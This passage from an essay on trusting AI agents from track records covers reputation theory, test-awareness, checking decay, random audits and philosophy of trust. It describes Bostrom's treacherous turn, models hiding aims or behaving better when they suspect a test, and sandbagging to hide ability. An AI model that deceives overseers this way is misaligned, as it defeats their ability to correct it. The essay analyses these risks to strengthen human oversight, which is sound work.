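Records are still useful in ordinary business. Sobel uses the theory to explain both how people sustain long-term arrangements without binding contracts and when they gain by exploiting a reputation. A supplier with years of orders ahead of it has more to lose from cheating than it could gain on any one order, so its record is a good guide to the next order even if the supplier is entirely selfish. The record becomes a worse guide when an order is unusually large or is likely to be the last.

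Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by praising each other and by making honest sales beforehand. The sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to ratings from valuable transactions, to keep trivial sales from dominating a seller's reputation. This is also a possible defence against such fraud, because it makes a false record more expensive to build. But if a $10 sale counts as one episode and a $10,000 sale as a thousand, the truster will be far too confident after one large sale. It would be better to keep a separate record for expensive items and accept that it is short.

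### Starting again under a new name

In Sobel's model, an enemy can cheat only once because the truster remembers who cheated. On the internet, the enemy may be able to open a new account and cheat again. An agent that got 5 of 20 migrations right has a trust level of 0.27 under the rule of succession, and it could raise this to 0.50 by changing its name.

In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick show that much cooperation can survive even when participants can start again under new names, if newcomers have to accept poor treatment from established participants. Suppose an established provider earns $100 a job, while a newcomer earns only $20 for each of its first five jobs. Starting again then costs $400, so an established provider won't cheat to gain an extra $300, but it may still cheat for $1,000.

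Honest newcomers also pay the $400, which is why Teacy objected to giving every newcomer the lowest possible trust level. But this cost may be hard to avoid. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one in a large population where participants meet at random, take part for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. To do much better, a market has to change those conditions, for example by giving each participant one identity that it can't replace. Someone then has to check who is behind each identity, which is harder for software agents because their owners can copy them.

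### Russell's chicken

A record can also mislead when the trustee doesn't care how it looks. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. If the chicken had used the rule of succession, its trust level would have risen with each feeding, reaching 201/202, or more than 99.5%, after 200 days, and would have been highest just before the owner killed it.

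Russell used the example to ask what justifies any expectation that the future will resemble the past. Someone deciding whether to trust can draw a narrower lesson from it, that different causes can produce the same record. The farmer feeds the chicken because he plans to eat it, not to deceive it. A farmer who kept the chicken as a pet would also have fed it every day, so 200 meals wouldn't have been enough for the chicken to tell which farmer it had. It would have learned more from what happened to last year's chickens than from another 200 meals.

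### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies a similar argument to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines years in which AI systems become more capable and cause fewer accidents. Driverless vehicles crash less often as their software improves, and people conclude from this and many similar cases that smarter systems are safer. Developers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, where it behaves well, and release it. In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, the system, which cooperated while it was weak, stops cooperating once it is strong enough to achieve its goals despite opposition.

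The argument has four premises.

1. The system has aims that conflict with those of its developers.
2. It understands that they would correct it or shut it down if they found out.
3. It can plan well enough to behave as they want for as long as it needs to.
4. It expects to have a better opportunity later, when they can no longer stop it.

If all four hold, good behaviour by the weak system is poor evidence about the strong one, since a system with harmless aims would have behaved the same way. The same reasoning applies to Sobel's enemy when the last task is very large. Developers decide how much a weak system can do, but they may not be able to limit what it can gain once it is powerful.

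Bostrom also gives a version without deceit that is closer to Russell's chicken. An AI system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to be helpful and pleasant. When it becomes more capable, it finds that it can achieve the same goal more reliably by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

The argument removes a reason for thinking that a system has no hidden aims, but it doesn't show that any particular system has them. Someone deciding whether to trust the system is left with whatever she believed beforehand. How worried she should be depends largely on how likely training is to produce hidden aims, and a record of good behaviour can't settle that.

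The premise about planning is also a matter of degree. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a system has no hidden aims. If a system with hidden aims would reveal them in one episode out of 100, 300 clean episodes should raise that confidence above 99%. If it would reveal them in only one episode out of 10,000, the same record leaves confidence at about 90%. A long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence when a system with hidden aims would be good at hiding them. Developers who train away every slip they notice could make this problem worse if the system learns to hide its aims instead of losing them.

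### Looking for evidence of other kinds

The most direct reply is to look for evidence about the system's motives and mechanisms, which correspond to what Lee and See call purpose and process. Researchers can study how training shaped a system, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. Suppose such a method detects 80% of systems with hidden aims and wrongly flags 10% of those without them. A clean result should raise the truster's confidence that the system has no hidden aims from 90% to about 98%. No number of successes could do this if a system with hidden aims would never slip. To estimate the 80% detection rate, researchers can train systems to have hidden aims and count how many the method catches, though aims that arise by accident may be harder to find.

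Another reply is to vary the tests by offering the system opportunities that look real, such as an unguarded password or a chance to copy itself to another computer. A system with harmless aims should leave these alone, while one that has hidden aims and is waiting for an opportunity may take them. This helps only if the opportunity seems good enough to take and the system doesn't recognise it as a test.

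People could also raise the stakes gradually, as employers do with new staff. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses this approach in a model where an adviser passes information to a decision maker who may be secretly biased. A biased decision exposes the bias, and the adviser provides no useful information after that. The adviser also chooses how much is at stake in each decision. If the possible bias is large, the adviser does best by starting small and multiplying the stakes each time by 4b², where b measures the size of the bias.

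In an example with a bias of 1 and ten decisions, each decision matters four times as much as the one before, and the last carries about 75% of the total stakes. The adviser starts out 90% sure that the decision maker is biased. The first six decisions together carry only 0.4% of the stakes, and even a biased decision maker chooses fairly in all of them, so the adviser learns nothing from them. Biased choices can occur from the seventh decision onward. A decision maker that has made no biased choice by the end of the ninth has a 50% chance of being unbiased, but if it is biased, it will act on its bias in the tenth.

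Raising the stakes in this way makes a biased decision maker behave fairly for longer, but it doesn't identify one early. Atakan and colleagues explain that the adviser doesn't want to, because he benefits from fair decisions in the meantime. Someone deciding whether to let an AI system run a power grid should have different priorities, since one betrayal at the end could outweigh all the earlier benefits.

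The same model suggests that she could expose a biased trustee sooner by raising the stakes slowly, which gives it less reason to wait. In the version with two decisions and a bias of 1, a biased trustee acts on its bias immediately if the second decision matters less than four times as much as the first. This is a good argument for increasing an AI system's responsibilities in many small steps rather than a few large ones. The argument is weaker for the system Bostrom describes, which expects so much from its final opportunity that no earlier one would tempt it.

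### Should test results count as episodes?

Developers test AI systems far more often than they could safely observe them in dangerous situations, so much of the record consists of tests. Counting a test as an episode in that record assumes the system would have done the same in real use.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that a model's good behavior in tests predicts good behavior in real use. Leading language models could often tell test scenarios from real use, and some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved less often when they took the situation for a test. When researchers weakened the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, some models misbehaved more. The effects differed between models and between tests, and they don't show that any model was deliberately waiting for a chance to misbehave.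 A model could simply have learned in training to be cautious in contrived dilemmas. With either explanation, test results are a less reliable guide to real use if the model is less cautious when a situation seems real.

The problem affects tests of behavior more than tests of skill. If a coding agent solves a hard problem in a test, it can solve that problem, whether or not it knew about the test, though it could still fail on purpose to hide an ability. If it passes up a chance to cheat, it may have shown only that it knows what the testers want to see. The programmer can therefore give test results a good deal of weight when estimating the agent's skill, but should give them much less when predicting how it will behave with nobody watching.

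Suppose an agent passes 990 of 1,000 tests of whether it respects limits on its file access. In 600 of the tests, it wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and it failed one of these. It failed nine of the other 400. Its overall failure rate is 1%, but the 2.25% rate in tests where it expressed no suspicion is the better forecast for real use. Even that may be too low, because an agent can recognise a test without saying so. If it silently recognised 200 of the 400 and behaved as well in those as in the first 600, it failed more than 4% of the remaining 200.

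Testers can make it harder for an agent to recognise a test by building scenarios from records of real work. They can also monitor how the agent behaves in actual use, which is what they want to predict, but a failure there may do real harm before anyone stops it.

When an agent recognises that it is being tested, a failure also deserves more weight than a pass. A pass is almost no evidence of the agent's motives if an agent with bad motives would have passed too. A failure can count in full, because the agent broke the rule even though it had a reason to behave. The exception is an agent that broke the rule because it thought the whole scenario was a game. A tester would have to examine the agent's reasoning to find that out.

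## How trust reduces checking, and what that does to the evidence

In her first week with the coding agent, the programmer read every change before she approved it, but by the tenth week she read few. The formulas so far show what she should conclude from a given series of outcomes, but her conclusions also affect which outcomes she sees. She finds many failures only by checking for them, and she checks less often once she trusts the agent.

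### When a check is worth the time

Suppose it takes her ten minutes to read a change, and reading it always reveals any failure that would otherwise lose her five hours. At her trust level of 0.935, a check saves about 19 minutes on average, so she should read everything. Once her trust level passes 0.967, a check saves less than ten minutes on average and she should stop. She has less reason to check if she reads carelessly. If her reading catches only half of the failures, she should stop at 0.933, which she has already passed.

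Checking less can therefore be a sensible response to a good record. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, go further and define trust as reduced monitoring of another agent's actions. Researchers can measure this kind of trust in a person or a program by counting how often the truster checks, without knowing what the truster believes.

Measuring trust by how little people check has a drawback, because people also check less when they are busy or bored. Chris, who ships bad code because of a Friday deadline, would count as trusting his agent. A researcher who uses this measure has to compare people who find checking equally burdensome and differ only in the track record they have seen.

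The calculation about the ten minutes also leaves out what the programmer learns by reading a change. She may prevent a failure, but she also finds out whether the agent succeeded, and she loses that information too if she stops reading.

### Cooperating without looking

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies reduced checking in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

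Tit-for-tat, a famous strategy for this game, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever the other player did last. A player using it needs to know what the other player did, and most models assume that finding out takes no effort. Han and colleagues instead lower a player's payoff for checking, because a customer may need time and effort to find out whether a sales chatbot recommended the best product or the most profitable one.

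Their alternative, a "trust-based cooperator", plays tit-for-tat until the other player's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold, which is three in the main simulations. From then on it always cooperates and checks only one round in four, at random. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

In a 50-round game where each check costs 0.25, tit-for-tat spends 12.5 on checking and ends with 37.5 if its partner always cooperates. The trust-based cooperator checks about 15 times, spends 3.7 and ends with 46.3.

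The danger is a "trust-based defector", which cooperates for three rounds to win trust and then defects. If the cooperator checks one round in four, it discovers the betrayal after four rounds on average. The defector gains 8 in that time, compared with the 47 it would have gained by cooperating to the end. If the cooperator checks only one round in 25, the betrayal lasts 21 rounds on average. The defector then gains about 43, nearly as much as an honest partner would, and the cooperator loses 21.

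Han and colleagues put these strategies in a simulated population of 100 players, along with tit-for-tat and players that always cooperate or always defect. Players tended to copy whoever was doing better. Trust-based cooperators were the most common type when a check used up to about 30% of what a player gains from a round of mutual cooperation. When checks used much more than that, players that always defect took over.

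Trust-based cooperators also did better in longer games, which give them more time to make up the payoff they lose while building trust. In games of about 20 rounds with very high stakes, they almost disappeared and trust-based defectors dominated. Trust-based cooperators that checked too rarely lost out to tit-for-tat when checking reduced payoffs slightly, and to trust-based defectors when it reduced them moderately.

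These results favour a truster who keeps checking a little. They may understate the benefits of trust, because defectors in the model know exactly when their partner will start checking less, while a real trustee would have to guess.

Checking less often can help when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and cooperation can collapse. A trust-based cooperator that checks one round in four misses three quarters of these accidental defections. The relationship survives the ones it misses, but they are also missing from the cooperator's record. In simulations by Perret and colleagues, trust-based strategies increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their moves.

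### When developers respond to trust

The players in these games are alike, but users and AI developers differ from each other. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which each developer makes either safe or unsafe AI. Users can adopt a product without ever checking it, refuse it, or check it and stop using it if it turns out to be unsafe. Some users who check do so less often after a run of good or bad results.

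In one version, a developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts its product. Safety costs 0.5, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty of 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round, and an unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, which lowers its average to 0.39 per round. If every user either adopts blindly or checks, unsafe AI is more profitable than safe AI only when more than about 89% of users never check.

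A small minority of users who check can keep developers building safe AI for everyone. But when all developers do so, each user does better by leaving the checking to others. In the simulations, this led to a repeating cycle when a check lowered a user's payoff by 0.5, an eighth of what users gain from safe AI. Users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and users started checking again. When checks lowered the payoff by less, developers kept building safe AI. When a check lowered it by 1, the market ended up with unsafe AI that almost nobody used.

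Bashir and colleagues find three stable outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that people adopt widely, and safe AI that people adopt widely. The third outcome is stable if the penalty for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of making it safe. They recommend combining penalties with easy ways to check whether AI is safe, such as accessible audits and published safety tests.

The model makes both remedies look easier than they are. It penalizes unsafe developers even if no user ever checks, which assumes that someone else detects them. It also leaves out developers that start safe and turn unsafe after winning trust, so users who relax after three good rounds never suffer for it. Han and colleagues' model includes trust-based defectors, which exploit exactly those users.

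### Trust between language models

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested whether six language models check a reliable partner less, using an escape-room game. Four agents each hold the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and they escape if one of them volunteers and gives all four answers correctly. An agent can't see the others' answers, only which agents have endorsed them, but it can pay a coin to see a puzzle and solve it for itself. A volunteer who gets any answer wrong dies, and if nobody volunteers in a round, a random agent dies. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins.

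Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it right or wrong on a fixed schedule. Chen compared each model with a version that had no memory of earlier games, to separate trust from general caution. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Fourth agent always right | Reduction | Fourth agent wrong in game 1 only |
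|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

Four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85% when their teammates proved reliable. The two smaller models cut it less, and the small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance.

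Most of this drop was in checks of the other two copies of the model, which had also been doing well. GPT-5.1 made 2.4 fewer checks per game, but by Chen's figures only about 0.1 of those would have been checks of the scripted fourth agent. For Claude Opus 4.6, it was about 1.0 out of 3.5. The experiment therefore shows that models check less in a team that keeps succeeding, but it is weaker evidence of how they judge one member of it.

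After an early failure, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much over the next ten games as if it had no memory, while Sonnet checked as much as when nothing had gone wrong. GPT-5.1 and Opus fell between those two levels. When the fourth agent was right for three games and then wrong for two, both Claude models checked more, with Opus rising from 1.33 to 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet from 2.20 to 2.87.

Models also differed in which agents they checked after a failure. After the early failure, 47% of GPT-5.1's checks were on the fourth agent, compared with 7% when it had no memory. The Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistakes.

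Two failures in a row drew a larger share of checks to the failing agent than two failures spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the fourth agent when that agent failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when it failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the models carry their memory as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story. Part of the gap may arise because a third of the games behind the lower figures took place before the second failure. The total number of checks was nearly the same in both cases, so clustering changed which agents the models checked.

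Models that trusted more did better in this game. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. In the conditions with failures, 99% of deaths among the Flash agents happened because no agent volunteered. But the game kills an agent for every round of hesitation, so it rewards quick decisions. Flash's behavior might be better suited to a task where delay does little harm and an error is a disaster. The finer differences between models are also uncertain, because there were only five runs with a reliable fourth agent and ten for each schedule of failures.

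### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn starts with the user's instruction and ends when the agent stops working.

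Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users are still collecting evidence about the agent, but with less effort.

Anthropic also had its Claude model infer the reasons for 500,000 interruptions from the session records, and the results offer partial support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of cases, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% they had already got enough help, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their minds about the task. So an interruption often doesn't mean that someone caught a mistake.

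Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because users found the setting.

It is also possible that few users changed at all. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose that 30% of new users are enthusiasts who approve automatically in 45% of their sessions, while the other 70% are cautious and do so in 10%. The average for new users is then about 20%. If most of the cautious users leave, so that enthusiasts make up 90% of those who reach 750 sessions, the average for that group is about 41%, even though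 nobody has become more trusting.

To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) does this for a related task, tracking 400 reviewers over 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents submitted to shared projects. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

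This is good evidence that individuals relax with experience, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to. A reviewer who had correctly learned that an agent writes good code would also approve more and comment less. The Decoder notes that even experienced Claude Code users leave more than 90% of work steps alone, but that may also be right if the agent is doing well. To find out whether people are still paying attention, someone has to give them a mistake to catch.

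### A planted dangerous command

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of such a test. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

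This makes it hard to believe that people who click "yes" are monitoring actively. But the test did not measure how many dangerous commands experienced users would catch if they had turned the requests off and were watching the work as it happened.

The testers may also have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which might have made them more careful.

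Growing trust explains only part of the result. If everyone had been as alert as testers were early in a session, before the agent had built up much of a record, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

The further decline in checking is roughly what someone who looked only at the record would choose. After 50 harmless requests, the rule of succession gives a probability of 51/52, or 98%, that the next one is harmless. But a single command can delete a database, and the record contains no information about how bad the rare failure will be, so this probability is a bad reason to stop reading the requests here, though it would be a good enough reason for most purposes.

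Anthropic published the study to justify replacing these requests, by default, with its own automated check, called "auto mode". Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did not get worse in longer sessions. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% still get through. Anthropic had an interest in making manual approval look bad, and it chose the comparison, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that less favourable conditions would probably only narrow it.

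Other companies also report that people stop reading these requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a core weakness of human oversight in submissions to a US government consultation. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out before the harmful request arrives.

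People may pay more attention when there are fewer decisions and each one matters more. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting. These rejections show that the same users can say no to the agent, but many may reflect taste rather than caution, because it is easier to have an opinion about a plan than about a single action.

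### How unchecked episodes inflate the record

Trust starts to distort the evidence it is based on when it leads people to skip checks. If the programmer approves a change without reading it and nothing obvious goes wrong, she will probably remember it as a success, even if it contains an error.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent 400 tasks a month, and the agent fails 5% of them every month. The company checks every task in the first month and fewer each month after. The company finds failures only by checking, and counts every unchecked task as a success. In the table, checks find the expected number of failures, and the trust level is based on the whole record so far.

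| Month | Tasks checked | Real failures | Failures found | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 0.948 |
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 20% | 20 | 4 | 0.971 |
| 4 | 5% | 20 | 1 | 0.978 |

The agent's record gets better every month, although the agent has not improved. By the end, the company has recorded only 35 of the agent's 80 failures in 1,600 tasks. The large number of apparent episodes also makes TRAVOS's confidence measure, γ, misleadingly high. It is about 0.99 for a margin of one percentage point, although the trust level is almost three points too high.

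An error of three percentage points matters when a failure does much more harm than a success does good. A success rate of 95% justifies handing over a task if a failure is up to 19 times as bad as a success is good. At a trust level of 0.978, the company would hand over tasks where a failure is up to 43 times as bad.

In this example the company followed a fixed timetable, but it could instead set the share of tasks it checks each month at 20 times the failure rate it recorded the month before. Suppose an agent really fails at 4% of tasks and the company checks all of them in the first month. It then checks 80% in the second month, misses the failures in the other 20%, and records a failure rate of only 3.2%. That lower rate reduces checking to 64% in the third month. After a year the company is checking 7% of tasks and recording a failure rate below 0.3%, though the agent still fails at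 4%.

Some failures come to light without a check, as when a program crashes. If half of the unchecked failures came to light this way, the company in the table would record a failure rate of 2.6% in the fourth month instead of 0.25%. The distortion is therefore worst for subtle failures, such as a security flaw that nobody exploits for a year.

A truster who refuses to rely on an agent gets no evidence that could correct her distrust, but she knows her record is short. Someone who relies on an agent without checking it gets little evidence that could correct her trust, and this is harder to notice because she has a long record, made up mostly of episodes she never looked at.

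### Counting only what was checked

The simplest correction is to leave unchecked episodes out of the record. The company in the table checked 700 tasks in four months and found 35 failures, a failure rate of 5%.

A reviewer can estimate the overall failure rate from the tasks she checks only if those tasks are typical, and people usually check the ones that look suspicious. Suppose she picks the 40 riskiest-looking tasks out of 400 and finds 8 failures, while another 12 failures go unnoticed among the rest. Her estimate is 20% if she divides by the tasks she checked and 2% if she divides by all 400. The real rate is 5%, but she can't work it out from her notes because she doesn't know how much higher than average the failure rate was among the tasks she picked.

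A random audit solves this problem. The company picks tasks at random, whether or not they look suspicious, and checks them thoroughly. If it audits one task in twenty, the total number of failures is about twenty times the number the audit finds. The company can still check suspicious tasks, as long as it keeps those results separate.

The company should audit tasks after the agent has finished them, or at least pick them in a way the agent can't predict. Otherwise, an agent that behaves better when it expects a check could earn a good record by behaving well only on the audited tasks.

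The accuracy of a failure rate estimate depends mainly on the number of audits, not the share of tasks they cover. The company found one failure in its 20 checks in the fourth month, which is compatible with a real failure rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. If the agent's failure rate had doubled that month, the company would still have had a 12% chance of finding no failures. A company with 40,000 tasks a month could learn its agent's failure rate quite precisely by auditing 1% of them, while a programmer with 40 tasks a month would have to check most of them.

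### A rule from the factory floor

Factory inspectors faced the same question long before software agents existed. In 1943 the engineer Harold Dodge published a rule for inspecting goods on a production line, summarised in the Bell Labs paper *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958). The inspector examines every item until a set number in a row are free of defects. She then examines only a random fraction until she finds a defect, and goes back to examining every item.

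This is almost the same as the trust-based cooperator's strategy. The main difference is that the inspector can trust a production line again after another clean run, while the cooperator never relaxes again once it has caught its partner defecting.

Decrouez and Robinson, in *Bias-Corrected Estimation in Continuous Sampling Plans*, give a formula for the share of items that the inspector examines in the long run. If items fail with probability q, she needs k good ones in a row before she relaxes, and she then examines a fraction f, the share is

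f/(f + (1 − q)ᵏ(1 − f))

The next table applies this to a truster who checks one task in four after a clean run of either 3 or 20. The figures in brackets are unnoticed failures as a percentage of all tasks.

| Real failure rate | Checked after a clean run of 3 | Checked after a clean run of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% (0.7%) | 29% (0.7%) |
| 5% | 28% (3.6%) | 48% (2.6%) |
| 20% | 39% (12.1%) | 97% (0.7%) |

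Three successes in a row are a poor test of reliability, because an agent that fails at a fifth of its tasks passes about half the time. The truster then checks less and misses most of the agent's failures. If the test is 20 successes in a row, the truster checks a good agent less but keeps checking a bad one almost constantly. The trust-based cooperator's threshold of three is enough against partners that always defect, but a truster needs a longer run to judge partners that fail only some of the time.

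The rule saves effort, but the record it produces can understate the failure rate. If a truster relaxes after a run of three successes and counts unchecked tasks as successes, she would record a failure rate of 1.4% for the agent that fails 5% of the time. Leaving out unchecked tasks removes most of the error. Decrouez and Robinson simulated inspectors who wait for a clean run of 50 and then immediately estimate the failure rate. When the real rate was 5%, the average estimate was about 4.2%, because these inspectors always stop right after a run of good luck. Decrouez and Robinson's correction raises the average to 4.8%.

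Their research was for the Australian government, which inspects imported food this way. For the riskier foods, inspectors examine every consignment until five in a row pass, then a quarter of them until another 20 have passed, and then one in 20. A failure at any point brings back full inspection. Each supply route has its own record, so a good producer's results don't reduce the checks on a bad one.

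### Auditing the checkers

An audit also depends on reviewers recognising the failures they see. If they catch only 13.6% of failures, as the testers did with the dangerous command, a company whose agent fails 5% of the time will record a failure rate of 0.7%, even if it reviews every task.

A company can measure how much its reviewers miss by planting faults in the work. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers find 10, or 20%. If they also find 4 genuine faults in 400 tasks, those tasks probably contain about 20. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. The company also has to remove the 40 planted faults that nobody noticed.

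*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for signs that a reviewer has stopped reviewing, such as no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. It also recommends rotating people between tasks, going back over past decisions, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when the work is approved. The last point applies to our programmer, who reviews the agent's changes herself and can go home earlier if she approves them.

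A company that audits one task in twenty misses 95% of the failures, and finds the rest only after any damage is done. In its submission to the US consultation, Microsoft argued for sending people only the actions that are uncertain or could have serious effects. That uses their attention sensibly, but on its own it would leave the company with no evidence about routine work. The programmer could do both by reading every change to the payment code before it goes live and carefully reading a few other changes, chosen at random, each week. Utah's prescribing pilot likewise moves from reviewing every case to reviewing a regular sample.

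## Whether trust that follows the evidence is really trust

The programmer now reads a random sample of her agent's changes and adjusts her trust level to match what she finds. Her estimate of how the agent will act is well founded, but some philosophers would deny that she trusts it at all, because they don't think trusting a decision maker is the same as having such an estimate.

According to Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, the political scientist Russell Hardin held that "I trust you" is equivalent to "I believe you are trustworthy". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on trust says that Hardin's rational truster makes a rough estimate of the other person's trustworthiness and corrects it as new evidence comes in. TRAVOS also updates an estimate with new evidence, using two counts.

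But Hardin thought trust required more than a probability. Simpson points out that you may be sure your worst enemy will expose your flaws at every opportunity, and nobody would call that trust. For Hardin, we trust people when we expect them to take account of our interests because they want their relationship with us to continue. A coding agent may not want anything, even though the company that sells it wants to keep its customers. Hardin therefore supports the idea that trust is a kind of expectation, but not the idea that we can trust anything predictable.

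### The accused friend

Faulkner (2018), in *Giving the Benefit of the Doubt*, imagines that the police find your estranged partner stabbed with your kitchen knife. Your fingerprints are on it and you had a motive, but you are innocent, and you ask a friend to believe you. She can still believe you, although she would have to reject an instrument's readings if she had equally good evidence that it was broken.

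One objection to treating trust as a well-founded estimate is that a friend can trust you against the evidence. Someone might accuse you of something, and your friend might believe your denial even though the balance of evidence, viewed impartially, indicates that you did it. She trusts you, but a well-founded estimate would have to follow the evidence, so her trust must be something other than an estimate of that kind. Judith Baker argued in 1987 that trust makes us resist evidence against the people we trust. Sarah Stroud, whom Faulkner discusses, thinks that friendship even demands this. In her view, good friends try to discredit the evidence, then interpret whatever remains as kindly as they can.

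However, much loyalty doesn't need such a bias. Suppose your friend knows you well enough to put the odds at 999 to 1 that you would never do what you are accused of, and the evidence is 100 times as likely if you are guilty as if you are innocent. She should still think there is about a 91% chance that you are innocent, while a detective who began at even odds should put it at about 1%. Faulkner excludes this explanation by stipulating that the evidence points to your guilt even after your friend has considered everything she knows about you, but such cases are much rarer.

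Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, gives a reason to doubt that loyalty against the evidence is trust in the full sense. In a version of her example, Ben has arranged to meet Ana for dinner. He hears that her friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening and doubts that she will come, but he decides to "trust" her and goes to the restaurant. When Ana arrives and learns of his doubt, she can fairly complain that it showed a lack of trust. Hieronymi concludes that full trust includes believing that the other person will do what we trust them to do. The value of a friendship can't support that belief, because it has no bearing on whether Ana will come. Ben therefore trusts her less the more he has to rely on such reasons.

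Berislav Marušić, whom Faulkner also discusses, thinks promises are different. Suppose a smoker who has failed to quit before says that this time she will. An observer would doubt her because of her record, but whether she quits is up to her, so a friend can reasonably take her word for it. This may be right about smokers, but it is a poor model for the agent that got 5 of 20 migrations right, because the agent did not fail for lack of resolve. If it reports that the next migration will work, the programmer should still look at its record.

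The sociologist Georg Simmel thought that all real trust goes beyond the evidence. He considered a farmer's belief that his crops will grow only a weak kind of inductive knowledge, whereas trust also contains an element of faith. Möllering develops this idea in *The Leap of Faith*, arguing that good reasons, familiar routines and gradual experience can support trust but never remove the uncertainty. The truster has to "suspend" the uncertainty, which means going ahead as if things had turned out well. For example, the members of a film crew may never have met, but they work together from the first day as if they trusted each other. Möllering's *The Nature of Trust* (2001) concludes that trust is much less closely tied to its grounds than people commonly assume.

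But the programmer can act under uncertainty without suspending it. When her trust level is 0.935, above her break-even point of 0.909, she hands over a task even though she expects about one failure in fifteen. She also keeps a copy of the old code, which would be pointless if she acted as though nothing could go wrong. She does make a leap, since no record can prove that the next task will resemble the earlier ones. But the farmer makes the same leap about his crops, so the leap can't be what separates trust from inductive knowledge.

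It can be wise to trust someone beyond the evidence. Richard Holton describes a shopkeeper who puts a convicted thief in charge of the till because she wants to give him a way back into society. This may work because people sometimes become more trustworthy when they are trusted. A programmer would have a similar reason to trust coding agents beyond the evidence if they made fewer mistakes when users expressed confidence in them, but she could test whether they do by counting their mistakes with and without such encouragement.

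Simpson concludes that there are several kinds of trust and that looking for a single definition is a mistake. He thinks our trust should follow the evidence when we care about results, but may go beyond it when we care about showing respect or sustaining a friendship. He argues that trust that follows the evidence is the normal kind, even between people, and that the main exception is repairing a relationship after a betrayal. His conclusion about people is open to dispute, but the case for following the evidence is stronger with a coding agent, because the programmer uses it to get results.

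### Betrayal and disappointment

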